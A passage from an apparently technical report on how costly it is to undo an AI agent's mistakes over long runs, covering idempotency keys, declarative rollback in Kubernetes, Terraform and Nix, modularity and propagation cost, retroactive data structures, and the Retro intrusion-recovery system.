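Lyu and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents. A blind write sets a value regardless of what was there before, while a read-modify-write depends on the previous value. They tell the two apart by whether repeating the write is harmless. Deleting an entry twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but repeating a request to create an entry can create two. The test is imperfect because a few read-modify-writes are also safe to repeat.

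The distinction matters when an owner wants to remove an early change and keep a later one. Suppose an item costs $50, the agent changes the price by mistake, and someone then makes a legitimate change.

| Mistaken change | Later change | Price now | Price without the mistake | How to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set to $100 | set to $120 | $120 | $120 | do nothing |
| set to $100 | add $5 | $105 | $55 | restore $50, then add $5 again |
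| add $50 | add $5 | $105 | $55 | subtract $50 |
| add $50 | raise by 5% | $105 | $52.50 | undo the raise, subtract $50, raise by 5% again |
| add $50 | set to $120 | $120 | $120 | do nothing |

When both changes are additions, the owner can remove the first without touching the second, even though neither is idempotent. If the later change is a blind write, which sets the price without reading its current value, it overwrites the first change and leaves nothing to undo in the price itself. Undo is hardest when the later change builds on the earlier one and the two don't commute.

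The system built by Lyu and colleagues follows the same logic when an agent's write arrives late. If a blind write that belongs after it has already set the value, the system records the late write but doesn't apply it. Otherwise, the system undoes the writes that belong after the late one, applies the late one, and reapplies the others.

But a write can look blind and still depend on an earlier value. Suppose the agent read the mistaken price of $100, added 20% itself and set the price to $120. The pricing tool received only an instruction to set $120, so this looks like the case in the top row of the table, where the owner can do nothing. Without the mistake, though, the agent would have read $50 and set the price to $60.

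Step 2 of the shop's run has the same problem. Setting the catalogue prices twice would do no harm, but every price came from the misread list. Replacing a tool that adjusts prices with one that sets them can even make the link between the prices and the list harder to find, because the calculation moves from the tool's log into the language model.

### Safe retries with idempotency keys

Creating an invoice isn't naturally idempotent, but a service can make it so. The agent attaches an idempotency key, a code that identifies the request. The service records the key when it accepts the request and ignores later requests with the same key. If the connection drops before a reply arrives, the agent can resend the request without creating a second invoice.

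*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists every state the services could be in after such a failure, given the evidence so far. The system blocks an action if it would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate payment, in any of those states. A retry with a valid key can pass this check, but one with an expired key may fail it even if a search finds no invoice, because the first request could still be on its way.

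In the main test, two language models each worked through 29 simulated cases twice, once given only the evidence and once also given a planner's suggestions for the next action. With the suggestions, they safely completed 30 of 58 cases and could show that they had done so, compared with 9 of 58 without them. The safety check also blocked fewer unsafe proposals, 123 instead of 317.

The suggestions raised completions from none to all four in the cases with expired keys, but made no difference in 11 of the 19 types of task. In a separate test without language models, fixed rules completed 28 of 37 cases, the same number as the planner, and took far less computing time. The evidence therefore supports giving a model good advice about recovery, but not this planner in particular. The planner also had a list of the possible results of future attempts, which an agent using real services wouldn't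 have.

These results are limited evidence about undoing a long run. Zhu and colleagues exclude tasks in which several operations change the same thing, such as two changes to one price, and their tasks have at most twelve operations. Even within these limits, the order of undoing matters, because the system restricts compensating for a step while something that depends on it exists or may still arrive.

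Like the Atomix tests, these concern interrupted work. An idempotency key can make it harder to correct work the agent has finished. If the agent sends a corrected invoice under the original key, the service may treat it as a repeat and ignore it. The agent needs a new key, and somebody has to cancel the first invoice separately.

### How a declarative system goes back

A declarative system starts from a description of the state that somebody wants. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat. A person sets the temperature, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off until the room reaches it. Going back to an earlier state takes four steps:

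1. A person restores the earlier description.
2. The software reads the actual state of the system.
3. It compares the two.
4. It makes whatever changes are needed to remove the difference.

Kubernetes repeats the last three steps continually. Kubernetes' *API Conventions* gives the example of someone changing a value from 2 to 5 and then to 3. The software needs only the latest description and the current state, so it can go straight to 3 and ignore any number of edits in between.

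Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, databases and other online infrastructure, makes the comparison when somebody runs it. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the current state of the objects it already tracks, compares that state with the description and proposes a list of changes. The owner can check this list to see what an undo would remove before Terraform changes anything.

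Nix, a tool for installing software, builds each version of a program in a separate directory, with a name calculated from everything that went into the build. A new version therefore doesn't overwrite the old one. NixOS, an operating system built on Nix, keeps earlier configurations of the whole machine in the same way. To undo a change, you switch to an earlier configuration, whose files are still there unless somebody has deleted them.

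In all three systems, the work depends on the difference between the current state and the desired one, and not directly on the number of steps that led there. Undoing one long run of edits can therefore take less work than undoing the same number of edits split across separate runs. Suppose a description has 200 settings, and each edit gives one randomly chosen setting a new value. About 79 settings differ from the original description after 100 edits, and about 199 differ after 1,000. Restoring the original takes about 199 changes after one run of 1,000 edits, but about 788 after ten separate runs of 100, each on its own copy of the system.

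### The shop with one price file

Restoring the whole description would also discard the new logo. The shop can avoid this if a program calculates its prices from a file with these lines:

| Line in the file | With the mistake | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's currency | dollars | euros |
| Dollars per euro | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Discount | 20% | 20% |
| Logo | new logo | new logo |

For an item that the supplier lists at 100, the program first produces a catalogue price of $100 and a discounted price of $80. The owner then changes the currency to euros by editing one line, which leaves the new logo in place. The program now produces $110 and $88, and it can also regenerate any invoices that the shop hasn't sent.

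The discounted price still depends on the currency, but the program has the formula and can recalculate it. Similarly, a spreadsheet cell with a formula updates when its inputs change, but a typed-in number doesn't. The owner no longer has to find and reverse everything derived from the mistake, as long as the program generated all of it.

### Later edits that assumed the mistake was correct

An agent that keeps working on the file may add lines that depend on the mistake even though no formula connects them to it. Suppose the agent notices that the shop is making too little profit on this supplier's products. The wrong currency is the reason, but the agent doesn't know that, so it adds a line raising the supplier's prices by 10%. The item now costs $110, which happens to be right. When the owner corrects the currency, the program calculates 100 × 1.10 × 1.10 and charges $121.

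The program has followed the file correctly. To get the right price, the owner also has to remove the 10% increase, which means working out why the agent added it. Comparing two versions of the file would show the increase but not the reason for it.

The faulty canary in the Kubernetes cluster is a real example. Correcting geo's description didn't change the canary, because agent B had copied the wrong image into a separate description, which the canary already matched. If B had been able to write "use the same image as geo" instead of the image's name, correcting geo would also have corrected the canary.

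Restoring an old version of the whole description avoids tracing such links, but it can remove good changes. Replacing an object's description in Kubernetes clears any field that the new version leaves out. The description may also contain values set by other programs, such as the number of copies an autoscaler chose to match traffic. Submitting last week's description could therefore undo an adjustment that the service needs today.

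### Data that the description leaves out

A declarative configuration usually specifies a database's size and software version, but not the customer orders stored in it. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes how Terraform can create, modify and destroy resources to match a configuration. If an agent deletes the lines for a database and applies the change, Terraform will normally destroy the database. Putting the lines back and applying again creates a new, empty one. Removing a database that the agent created by mistake would also delete any orders added since, as happened to the lost row in the SQLite test.

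Even when the data survives, the old software may not be able to use it. Traugott and Brown (2002) point out in *Why Order Matters* that once a changed machine has run for a while, its data may no longer be compatible with the earlier version of its programs. For example, an update to the shop's software might convert all the orders to a new format. Restoring the old version number then brings back a program that can't read them. Somebody has to convert the orders back, and there are more of them the longer the new version has been running.

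Some operators, which are programs that manage applications in Kubernetes, have failed in a similar way. Gu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Acto*, tested eleven operators and found 56 serious new bugs. Developers confirmed 42 of them and fixed 30. One bug affected ZooKeeper, a service that helps distributed programs coordinate. When the operator reduced the number of ZooKeeper nodes and later increased it again, the new nodes tried to reuse the old nodes' storage, which contained outdated membership information, and failed to start. Every later attempt to change the number of nodes hung.

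A person who reduced the number by mistake and then restored it would have had the original description back but not a working system. Developers can fix bugs like this, and a search for bugs doesn't show how often reverting a description fails in ordinary use. But the problem seems to extend beyond a single program. Gu (2026) identifies faults in how operators interact with the systems they manage as the largest kind of operator failure that testing tools had not yet addressed.

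### Drift and the order of changes

A system can also drift from its description when people or agents change it directly. If somebody edits a managed server by hand, Terraform can detect the difference and produce a plan to reverse it, even if the edit was an emergency repair. It won't normally detect a separate server that an agent created without Terraform.

Configuration tools on individual computers also miss changes to files outside their descriptions. Traugott and Brown observe that such tools often manage a few hundred files or fewer, and that nobody can know in advance whether a later change will depend on an unmanaged file. An agent with shell access can easily create or alter files that no description covers.

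Sometimes the same description produces a different result later. Traugott and Brown had lists of software packages that installed correctly at first but failed a few weeks later because the public servers had newer versions by then. The price file would have a similar problem if it used the current exchange rate instead of a fixed one. If the euro had risen to $1.12, correcting the currency would give a price of $112, but the shop would have charged $110 without the mistake.

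Traugott and Brown also argue against declarative tools more generally. A tool that changes the computer it runs on can change its own behavior, so the result may depend on the order of the changes. Suppose a computer has software A, and an update B replaces part of A and then installs C. Removing B doesn't bring back A, because part of A is gone and C is still there. They conclude that a language that ignores the order of changes can't fully describe the managed part of a disk unless it lists the complete contents.

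Some changes are independent, but their independence is hard to prove. Traugott and Brown cite a study in which the installation order of Linux packages mattered even though the packages listed no dependency on each other. Testing every order quickly becomes impractical, since eight changes can happen in 40,320 orders, which would take 4.6 years to test at one hour each.

The argument in *Why Order Matters* rests on practical experience and a thought experiment that the paper describes as not fully rigorous, and its authors had developed a tool that applies changes in a fixed order. The argument is also weaker against newer systems such as Nix, which puts each version in its own directory, so update B wouldn't overwrite part of A. But Nix doesn't roll back a database's records along with its software, so the objection about incompatible data still holds. In *Thoughts on systems management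 methods*, Kauhaus calls reading *Why Order Matters* a career-changing moment and discusses it alongside a hosting company's move to NixOS.

Burgess and Couch take the opposite view of order. They recommend reapplying the current description, which overrides earlier mistakes regardless of the order in which they happened. Traugott and Brown advise against removing old changes from the record once they have reached working machines, and prefer to add a correction. Both approaches move the system forward to a state that works now, which may be one it has never been in before.

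### Invoices that customers have already received

Neither approach can bring back the emails. Burgess and Couch give the example of a computer that loses its firewall and catches a virus. Restoring the firewall doesn't remove the virus. Undoing all the consequences would require control over everything the computer had been in contact with, which for a virus could be almost the entire Internet.

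A declarative system can reverse some effects outside itself. The Kubernetes documentation describes a controller that gets extra machines from outside the cluster when it needs them. If somebody sets the number of machines too high and then corrects it, a controller can give the extra ones back, though whoever runs the cluster may have to pay for the time they had them.

The shop could treat its invoices similarly. The owner could describe the wanted state as "every customer has a correct invoice", and a program could compare this with the record of sent emails and send any corrections needed. That would save the owner a lot of typing, but the corrections would still be compensation.

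The amount of compensation depends partly on how long the mistake stayed in place. In the Kubernetes example, the system can skip the value of 5 if the next edit comes quickly enough. If the value stays at 5 for a day, the system will probably start the extra copies of the program, and those copies may process orders or send emails. Restoring the description removes the copies but doesn't undo any orders they processed or emails they sent.

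### Which part of the cost becomes additive

In a declarative environment, restoring the described settings takes no more work than changing each setting once, however many times the agent edited it. Similarly, the program needs to recalculate each price only once after the correction, even if the agent has changed the discount fifty times.

The work of checking the agent's later decisions can still be superadditive. If the owner has to read every edit from the first mistake onward, the number of edits follows the chain model. Reading a line usually takes less time than reversing a step, so the total time may be much smaller, but it grows in the same way. Stored data and outside effects add work that may depend more on how long the mistake was live than on how many edits the agent made.

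How much work the owner saves therefore depends on what the agent puts in the file. If the agent sets a sale price at 20% below the catalogue price, the sale price will update when somebody corrects the currency, but if it enters $80, the owner will have to find and correct that line.

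## Does splitting work into loosely coupled parts keep undo cheap?

A mistake can spread only to steps that use its results. Suppose the shop has ten suppliers, and the agent's work for each one doesn't depend on its work for the others. If the agent misreads one supplier's price list, the mistake can affect only that supplier's prices and invoices. The owner doesn't have to undo any work for the other nine, however long the run continues.

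Programmers call such parts modules. If a run has m modules of b steps each, and no dependency crosses from one module to another, an error can require undoing at most b steps. The expected cost of repairing the whole run is

m × f(b)

where f(b) is the expected cost for one module. The cost may still grow faster than the length inside a module, but as long as b stays the same, the total grows only in proportion to the number of modules. In the chain model, with 1% of steps wrong, the owner of a single 1,000-step chain can expect to undo 901 steps. With a hundred separate modules of ten steps, the expected total is about 53.

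### The two watchmakers

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates the value of stable parts with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches with about 1,000 parts, and customers' phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. When the phone interrupts him, he loses only the group he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus goes out of business.

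Hora must complete 111 assemblies for each watch: 100 small groups, ten larger ones and the watch itself. If each added part carries a 1% chance of interruption, Hora finishes about nine in ten assemblies without interruption. Tempus finishes a watch in about four of every 100,000 attempts. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

The estimate is about twice too high. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for an MIT course, gives a corrected calculation based on an analysis by Tom Leighton. Let p be the chance of an interruption, and let Sₖ be the expected number of steps needed to get k parts to hold together. The watchmaker first needs k − 1 parts in place and then has to add one more without an interruption. An interruption means starting again, so this takes 1/(1−p) tries on average:

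Sₖ = (Sₖ₋₁ + 1) / (1−p), with S₀ = 0

The solution is

Sₖ = [1/(1−p)ᵏ − 1] / p

For Tempus, k is 1,000, which gives 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each group of ten, or 1,174 for the whole watch, so Tempus takes 1,973 times as long. Simon multiplied by the work lost per interruption, but he should have used the work lost per assembly, since Hora finishes most assemblies without losing any work.

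Larger groups than Hora's would also work. By the same formula, a watch made from ten groups of 100 parts would take about 1,743 steps, only about 50% more than Hora's. Most of the reduction in steps comes from never having all 1,000 parts at risk at once.

### Interruptions and hidden mistakes

Tempus sees immediately that a watch has fallen apart, but an agent's mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. It is more like a faulty part that Hora finds only after finishing the watch. Hora would then have to redo three assemblies, which takes about 30 steps instead of 1,000: the small group with the faulty part, the larger group around it and the watch itself.

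Replacing only the faulty group works if the corrected one fits in the same place. If Hora had filed down other parts to fit the faulty group, he would have to replace those parts too. Similarly, if an agent raises prices to compensate for low profits caused by a wrong currency, correcting the currency also requires undoing the price increase.

Modules that use each other's results can still be easy to repair if somebody checks each one before the next builds on it. Suppose each module builds on the one before it, and a check at the end of each module catches an existing error with probability c. The agent then builds an average of (1−c)/c further modules on an error before anyone catches it. That is a quarter of a module if the checks catch 80% of errors, and nine modules if they catch 10%. The calculation assumes that a check is just as likely to catch an error that earlier checks missed.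 In practice, a check that missed the wrong currency once would probably miss it again.

### Weak links between modules

Few systems divide into completely separate parts. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. One of his examples is a perfectly insulated building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room will have a nearly even temperature after several hours, but the rooms may still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building will be at almost the same temperature.

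Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer in each room is enough to predict how temperatures will change. Errors in an agent's work may also stay local at first and spread later. An owner who notices the wrong currency the same afternoon may find it in only one module, but a month later it may have reached several.

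The comparison fails in one respect, because heat from a hot cubicle weakens as it spreads but a wrong number doesn't. If one module copies a wrong price from another even once, the copy is as wrong as the original, and so is everything calculated from it. Having few links between modules is therefore much less reassuring for undo than for heat.

### What nine extra links can do

Suppose the agent takes ten steps for each of the ten suppliers, finishing one supplier before starting the next. Within each supplier's module, every step after the first uses the one before it, so the ten modules have 90 links in all. The table shows the effect of adding nine more links, assuming a single mistake that is equally likely at any of the 100 steps.

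| Extra links | Example | Average steps to undo | Most steps to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | every supplier handled separately | 5.5 | 10 |
| From the first supplier's first step to the first step for each other supplier | the agent looks up the exchange rate once and reuses it | 6.4 | 100 |
| From each supplier's last step to the next supplier's last step | each module ends by updating a running sales forecast | 10 | 19 |
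| From the first supplier's last step to the first step for each other supplier | the agent turns its first results into a template | 14.5 | 100 |
| From each supplier's last step to the next supplier's first step | the agent sets each supplier's prices by comparison with the previous one's | 50.5 | 100 |

Adding 10% more links can multiply the average work of undoing by nine. In the bottom row, the added links join ten short chains into one chain of 100 steps. The same number of links adds much less work with the sales forecast, because only a module's last step uses the forecast.

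The exchange rate barely changes the average, since only one step in 100 has more descendants than before. But an error in that step affects all 100 steps, so the owner would do well to check it with particular care.

The choice of modules matters too. Here the owner has divided the work by supplier. If it were divided by task instead, into prices, invoices and stock orders, a misread price list would affect all three modules. Saltzer warns in his notes that it can be very hard to find the right hierarchy among thousands of plausible but wrong ones, and that a hierarchy may need more components or rule out a useful function. For example, a strict division by supplier would prevent the shop from offering a discount to customers who buy goods from two suppliers at once.

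### How programmers measure coupling

In software research, propagation cost measures how far a change can spread. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, in *Exploring the Duality*, calculate it from a square matrix with a row and a column for each source file, marking a cell when one file calls a function in another. Multiplying this matrix by itself gives the dependencies that pass through one intermediate file, and higher powers give longer paths. They combine the results into a matrix of all direct and indirect dependencies, counting each file as dependent on itself.

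The propagation cost is the share of marked cells in the combined table. It equals the average percentage of files that a change to one file could affect. The same calculation works for an agent's steps. In the original eight-step run, 23 of the 64 cells are marked, so the propagation cost is 36%. For the ten suppliers, it ranges from 5.5% without extra links to 50.5% for a single chain.

In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005) found that the Linux operating system was more modular than the first version of the Mozilla web browser. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser, which made it more modular than Linux. Developers can therefore make a large system less tightly coupled by redesigning it.

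*Exploring the Duality* compares products that do similar jobs:

| Product type | More modular product | Less modular product |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processing | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

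In Solaris, a change to one file could affect over 2,400 others on average. StarCalc has a lower density of direct dependencies than Gnumeric, but a change to one of its files could affect, on average, more than twice as large a share of the program. As with the nine extra links, the position of the dependencies matters more than their number. GnuCash consists mostly of small modules with few links between them, plus a central block of files that much of the program uses. An error in that block could spread widely, as could an error in the shared exchange rate.

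MacCormack and colleagues also report that propagation cost tends to stay constant or fall as a program grows. But propagation cost is a percentage of the program's files, so if it stays constant while the program doubles in size, an average change can affect twice as many files. If the number of errors also doubles, the total repair work could rise fourfold, at least while errors are rare. For repair work to grow only in proportion to size, the percentage has to halve each time the program doubles.

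According to *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (2013), a change to a random file in the Firefox web browser could affect ten other files directly, on average, and more than 2,300 indirectly. Direct dependencies were becoming less dense, but the average share of files that a change could reach had stayed steady. Cutting direct dependencies therefore doesn't necessarily limit how far a change can spread.

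These figures are only a rough guide to how many files an undo would affect. A change that could affect 2,400 files may affect only three, since the others may use a part that stayed the same. Tracking function calls also misses some connections. Benkoczi, Gaur and colleagues (2018) argue that files can have hidden dependencies, which show up when programmers repeatedly change the same files together. Developers' impressions aren't a good substitute for these figures. MacCormack and colleagues write that the commercial managers they work with almost always think their designs are highly modular, but that the source code rarely matches the neat boxes they draw.

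### Branches, worktrees and sandboxes

People who use coding agents already separate work with branches, worktrees and sandboxes. A branch is a separate line of changes in Git. A worktree is an extra folder with one branch's files, so two agents can edit the same program without overwriting each other's files. A sandbox goes further by giving the agent a closed environment with its own files and running programs, and often a separate test database.

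An agent's work on an unmerged branch is easy to discard because the owner can delete the branch, however many edits it contains. This also discards the good edits, so save points along the way are useful. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide to working with coding agents, recommends a Git commit (a saved version that the owner can still reverse) after each verified unit of work.

The guide's example shows why a single edit is too small a unit to undo. An agent renames a function, then updates the 12 places that call it, the tests and finally the documentation. Going back to just after the renaming would leave 12 callers using a name that no longer exists. The useful save points are before the renaming and after the agent has finished and tested all the related changes.

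SE-ML recommends backups for anything Git doesn't store, such as a database. It also advises taking a snapshot of the whole environment before a major change, keeping tasks small and testing the rollback procedure from time to time. These precautions make a module easier to undo, but a wrong result can still pass every test. If the shop's tests only check that each price is a positive number, prices in the wrong currency will pass and the agent will commit them as a verified unit.

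Some systems instead let several agents share a set of files but assign each agent different ones to change. Lyu and colleagues cite Claude Code's agent teams, which are instructed to work on separate sets of files. Somebody must then know in advance what each agent will need to change, which is often impossible because agents plan as they go. Each agent can also still read the others' work, which is how the faulty image spread in the Kubernetes case.

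### Merging checks the text, not the meaning

A branch separates an agent's work only until somebody merges it. Suppose one agent changes the shop's catalogue so that prices include sales tax, while another agent, on its own branch, changes the invoice program to add sales tax. Each change is correct by itself. Git can merge them without a conflict because they are in different files, and customers will then pay the tax twice.

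Lyu and colleagues point out that merged code may not even compile. A person or a language model can review it, but the reviewer has to infer each agent's intent from the merged code, and usually can't. If nobody notices the double tax, later steps will use the wrong totals. Deleting the original branches no longer helps, because the main version now contains their changes.

Some systems have rules for combining changes automatically. These work well for changes that give the same result in any order, such as two agents adding different tags to a product. Lyu and colleagues note that most business rules don't fit this pattern, and that the method can't protect a rule that covers several items at once. For example, if the shop limits total discounts to 20%, two agents could each add a 15% discount and stay within the limit on their own branches, but the merged version would exceed it.

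### Systems that nobody can copy

A sandbox works best when the agent can make all its changes there and the owner can then move the finished result into real use, but often this isn't possible. Lyu and colleagues observe that nobody can fork a production database or an active Kubernetes cluster the way a programmer forks a folder of code. The shop can copy its order database for a rehearsal, but customers keep placing orders in the live one. A change that worked on the copy may fail on the new orders, and any mistake will affect real customers.

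A sandbox also has to block every route out, including tools that send email and live credentials like the one the agent found at PocketOS.

### One agent working in every module

Even completely separate files don't help if the same mistaken belief guides the work in all of them. Suppose the agent reads on the first supplier's list that prices are in dollars, wrongly concludes that this is true of every supplier, and then handles the other nine in separate branches. A search would find ten modules with no references between them, but the agent set the prices in all ten based on the same early conclusion in its context.

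Starting each module with a fresh context removes this link. Lyu and colleagues describe some systems that pass the full context from one agent to the next and others that clear it, so that the next agent has to read the current state again. Clearing the context takes extra time and tokens, but it gives the next agent a chance to read the currency correctly, unless the first agent saved its conclusion in a shared memory or an instructions file.

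Ten fresh agents may still all make the same mistake, especially if they use the same model and the price lists are equally confusing. The owner would then have to repair ten modules, but could repair each one separately, so the work would grow no faster than the number of modules.

Research on human developers suggests another possible benefit of separate contexts. In four of the five product types that MacCormack and colleagues compared, the more modular product came from a large, dispersed community of volunteers and the less modular one from a smaller, more closely connected team. The exception was the spreadsheet Gnumeric, where a few developers wrote most of the code. It was the least modular of the open-source products, though still more modular than StarCalc, the spreadsheet it was compared with. One explanation is that people who rarely talk to each other create fewer connections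 between their parts of a program. Agents that can't see each other's work might do the same. This analogy is suggestive at most, because the study covered only five product types and the developers may have chosen modular designs deliberately. Isolated agents would also lose an advantage of closely connected teams, which can improve a product by using what they know about its other parts.

### How often do agents' tools depend on each other?

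Most agent tools seem to have little to do with one another, based on a graph of dependencies between 50,011 tools from public registries. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built the graph from the tools' descriptions to help train an agent that runs independent tool calls at the same time, which requires knowing which calls must wait for others.

Yue and colleagues first shortlisted pairs of tools whose inputs, outputs and descriptions seemed compatible. Three language models then voted on whether one tool in each pair depended on the other, and a fourth broke ties. The researchers accepted 147,503 links from about 3.4 million judgments. Of these, 43,087 were hard links, where one tool needs a value or state that another produces. The other 104,416 were soft links, where the order may matter depending on the task and the values involved. About a third of the tools, 16,991, had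 no accepted dependency.

The graph contains only about one in 17,000 of the roughly 2.5 billion possible links among its 50,011 tools. Much of this sparseness, which makes the tools look very loosely coupled, comes from the breadth of the collection. A tool that reports football scores has no reason to depend on one that converts currencies. But an agent picks tools that help with the same task, and these are much more likely to use each other's results. Pairs that didn't make the shortlist also count as unlinked, although some may be related.

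A link between two tools in the graph means that one can supply something the other needs. In a given run the user may supply it instead, so a link doesn't always mean that one step depends on another. The graph also contains each tool only once, while an agent may call the same tool fifty times, with only some calls depending on earlier ones. The demonstration runs that Yue and colleagues used for training averaged only about 3.5 tool calls, so we can learn little from them about how dependencies build up over hundreds of steps.

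The most serious gap is the agent's context, which can also carry information between any two tools. If the agent reads a price from an imported list and types it into an email, the email depends on the import, but a graph of the tools may not show that dependency.

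## Can a system trace which later actions were affected and keep the rest?

The shop's owner could go back to step 1, correct the currency and have the agent repeat every later step. That would fix the shop's own records, but the agent would also redo work that was fine, such as the new logo. Tracing the affected steps is worthwhile only if it takes less work than repeating the rest of the run.

Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of this problem for data structures, such as the lists and queues in which programs store data. Demaine, Iacono and Langerman (2007), in *Retroactive Data Structures*, call a data structure retroactive if a program can add or remove an operation in its past and see the result in the present. One of their examples is a customer who has two charge cards from the same company and pays the wrong account. The company agrees to move the payment, but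 the next bill includes a late fee. The company removes the fee after a second call, but the bill after that includes interest on the fee. Each time, the company fixes one effect of the mistake but not the effects that followed from it. If it could change the payment's destination in the past, all the later bills would be correct.

### Rewinding and replaying

A program can make any data structure retroactive, meaning its past operations can be changed, by saving whatever each operation overwrites. To change a past operation, the program reverses the later ones, makes the change and performs the later ones again. If there are r later operations and each takes time T, this takes time proportional to r × T.

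Sometimes no method is faster than unwinding and redoing every later action. Demaine and colleagues prove this with two numbers, X and Y, which both start at 0. Each operation either adds a value to one of them or multiplies Y by X.

| Operation | Y if X is 0 | Y if X is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to Y | 3 | 3 |
| Multiply Y by X | 0 | 30 |
| Add 2 to Y | 2 | 32 |
| Multiply Y by X | 0 | 320 |
| Add 5 to Y | 5 | 325 |

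Suppose somebody discovers at the end that X should have been 10 from the beginning. Y should then be 3 × 10² + 2 × 10 + 5, or 325. With n multiplications, Y is a polynomial of degree n in X. Computing Y for a new X takes a number of steps proportional to n, whatever the program has prepared in advance, which is about as much work as replaying the operations.

This proof applies to idealized computers that can handle numbers of any size in one step. For a more realistic computer, Demaine and colleagues could prove only that the work grows at least about as fast as the square root of r. Chung, Demaine and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Bounds on Retroactive Data Structures*, closed most of this gap by assuming any one of three standard conjectures. One of these is that it takes roughly n² time to decide whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. They describe a problem in which an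 ordinary operation takes time T, but a retroactive one takes at least

T × m^(1−o(1))

in the worst case, where m is the total number of operations and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks toward zero as m grows. Rewinding and replaying takes at most about T × m, so no general method can do much better.

### Data structures that allow shortcuts

Many common data structures are much easier to correct than the worst case. The easiest are those whose operations commute and have inverses, like the price additions in the earlier example. Demaine and colleagues also found fast methods for several structures in which the order matters. The table shows how the time for one change grows with the number of operations, m.

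| Structure | Time to correct the present | Time if the program must also answer questions about the past |
|---|---|---|
| Queue (first in, first out) | constant | log m |
| Stack (last in, first out) | log m | log m |
| Priority queue (most urgent first) | log m | √m × log m |

For a million operations, log m is about 20 and √m × log m is about 20,000, while a replay could involve up to a million operations.

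The priority queue shows why the two columns can differ. Suppose a warehouse ships the most urgent waiting order every hour, and in four hours it ships orders 1, 2, 3 and 4. Someone then finds that order 0, which was more urgent than any of them, should have been on the list from the start. With order 0 on the list, the warehouse would have shipped orders 0, 1, 2 and 3, leaving order 4 waiting. The corrected list of waiting orders differs from the current one by a single entry, so it is easy to find, but all four shipments would have been different.

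An agent's owner can face the same situation. Correcting the current state may require changing only one record, even if dozens of messages the agent sent were wrong when it sent them. A fast method for correcting the record doesn't reduce the work of compensating for the messages.

### How far the limit applies to agents

The lower bound concerns the worst case, and an agent's run may have far fewer dependencies. The bound is roughly proportional to the number of later operations, as is the work of repeating them, so it doesn't show that repairing one mistake gets disproportionately harder as a run gets longer. It does rule out a general repair method that always takes much less work than repetition. Chung and colleagues point out that changes to the recent past still take little work because there is little to replay.

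Repair is also harder for agents than for data structures. A retroactive data structure applies the same later operations to corrected data, but an agent might have chosen different operations if the data had been right. In the earlier example of the price file, the data structure would correct the currency but keep the 10% increase that the agent added because of the mistake. That result is correct by the data structure's definition, but the shop would overcharge. Finding out what the agent would have done with the right currency requires running the language model again, which usually takes far more computation than repeating an addition.

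### How Retro repairs a computer after a break-in

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, applied rewinding and replaying to a whole Linux computer. Their system, Retro, replays only part of the computer's history. While the computer runs, Retro saves periodic copies of its files and logs what each program reads and writes. These records form an action history graph, which links programs and files through the actions that connect them. After a break-in, the repair works as follows:

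1. The administrator identifies the attacker's first action.
2. Retro restores the files that this action changed and treats the action as if it had done nothing.
3. It uses the graph to find later actions that may have used the changed files.
4. It compares the new inputs of each of these actions with the old ones. If they are equivalent, it leaves the action alone.
5. If they differ, it restores whatever the action changed, runs the action again and follows the new results in the same way.

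Because of the comparison in step 4, Retro may not have to repair every descendant. Suppose the shop's agent rewrites the discount rule using the corrected prices and gets the same 20% discount as before. The stock order can then stay, even though it is a descendant of the misread price list, because it used only that rule. The invoices still have to change because they also used the prices.

The comparison works better with detailed records. Every login on a Linux computer reads the password file, so an attacker who adds one account seems to affect every later login. Retro also logs certain function calls inside programs, which lets it repeat only the lookup of a particular user's entry. If the lookup returns the same result as before, Retro can keep the rest of that login.

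Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks. Two came from a honeypot, a computer they had left open to attract attackers. They designed two more to be especially difficult and took six from tests of an earlier recovery system called Taser. Retro removed the effects of all ten without discarding legitimate work. For the honeypot attacks and the two difficult ones, they counted how many programs, function calls and files Retro had to repair. The ordinary work on the computer involved 1,261 programs, function calls and files.

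| What the attacker did | Items repaired | Items repaired if Retro didn't compare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the administrator's password | 7 | 724 |
| Erased entries from the system logs | 99 | 100 |
| Added an account and altered a document tool | 190 | 874 |
| Replaced the login program | 880 | 880 |

The share of later actions that could be kept ranged from almost all to none. Few actions depended on the administrator's password, but every user had logged in through the replaced login program. To repair the login program attack fully, the administrator would have had to redo each of those sessions by hand, which Kim and colleagues concede would be impractical on a real system.

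They count six attacks in which Retro needed no help from a person, although their detailed results show only five. In one of these, an attacker changed some database records, and a legitimate user then ran a script that updated others. Retro restored the old database and ran the script again, which kept the user's updates. The undo in the SQLite test described earlier lost the later row because it could not repeat the work that added it.

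Repair time depends mainly on how much the mistake affected, not on how long the log is. One small repair took 0.3 seconds when the log contained little else, and 4.7 seconds when the log was about 10,000 times as large.

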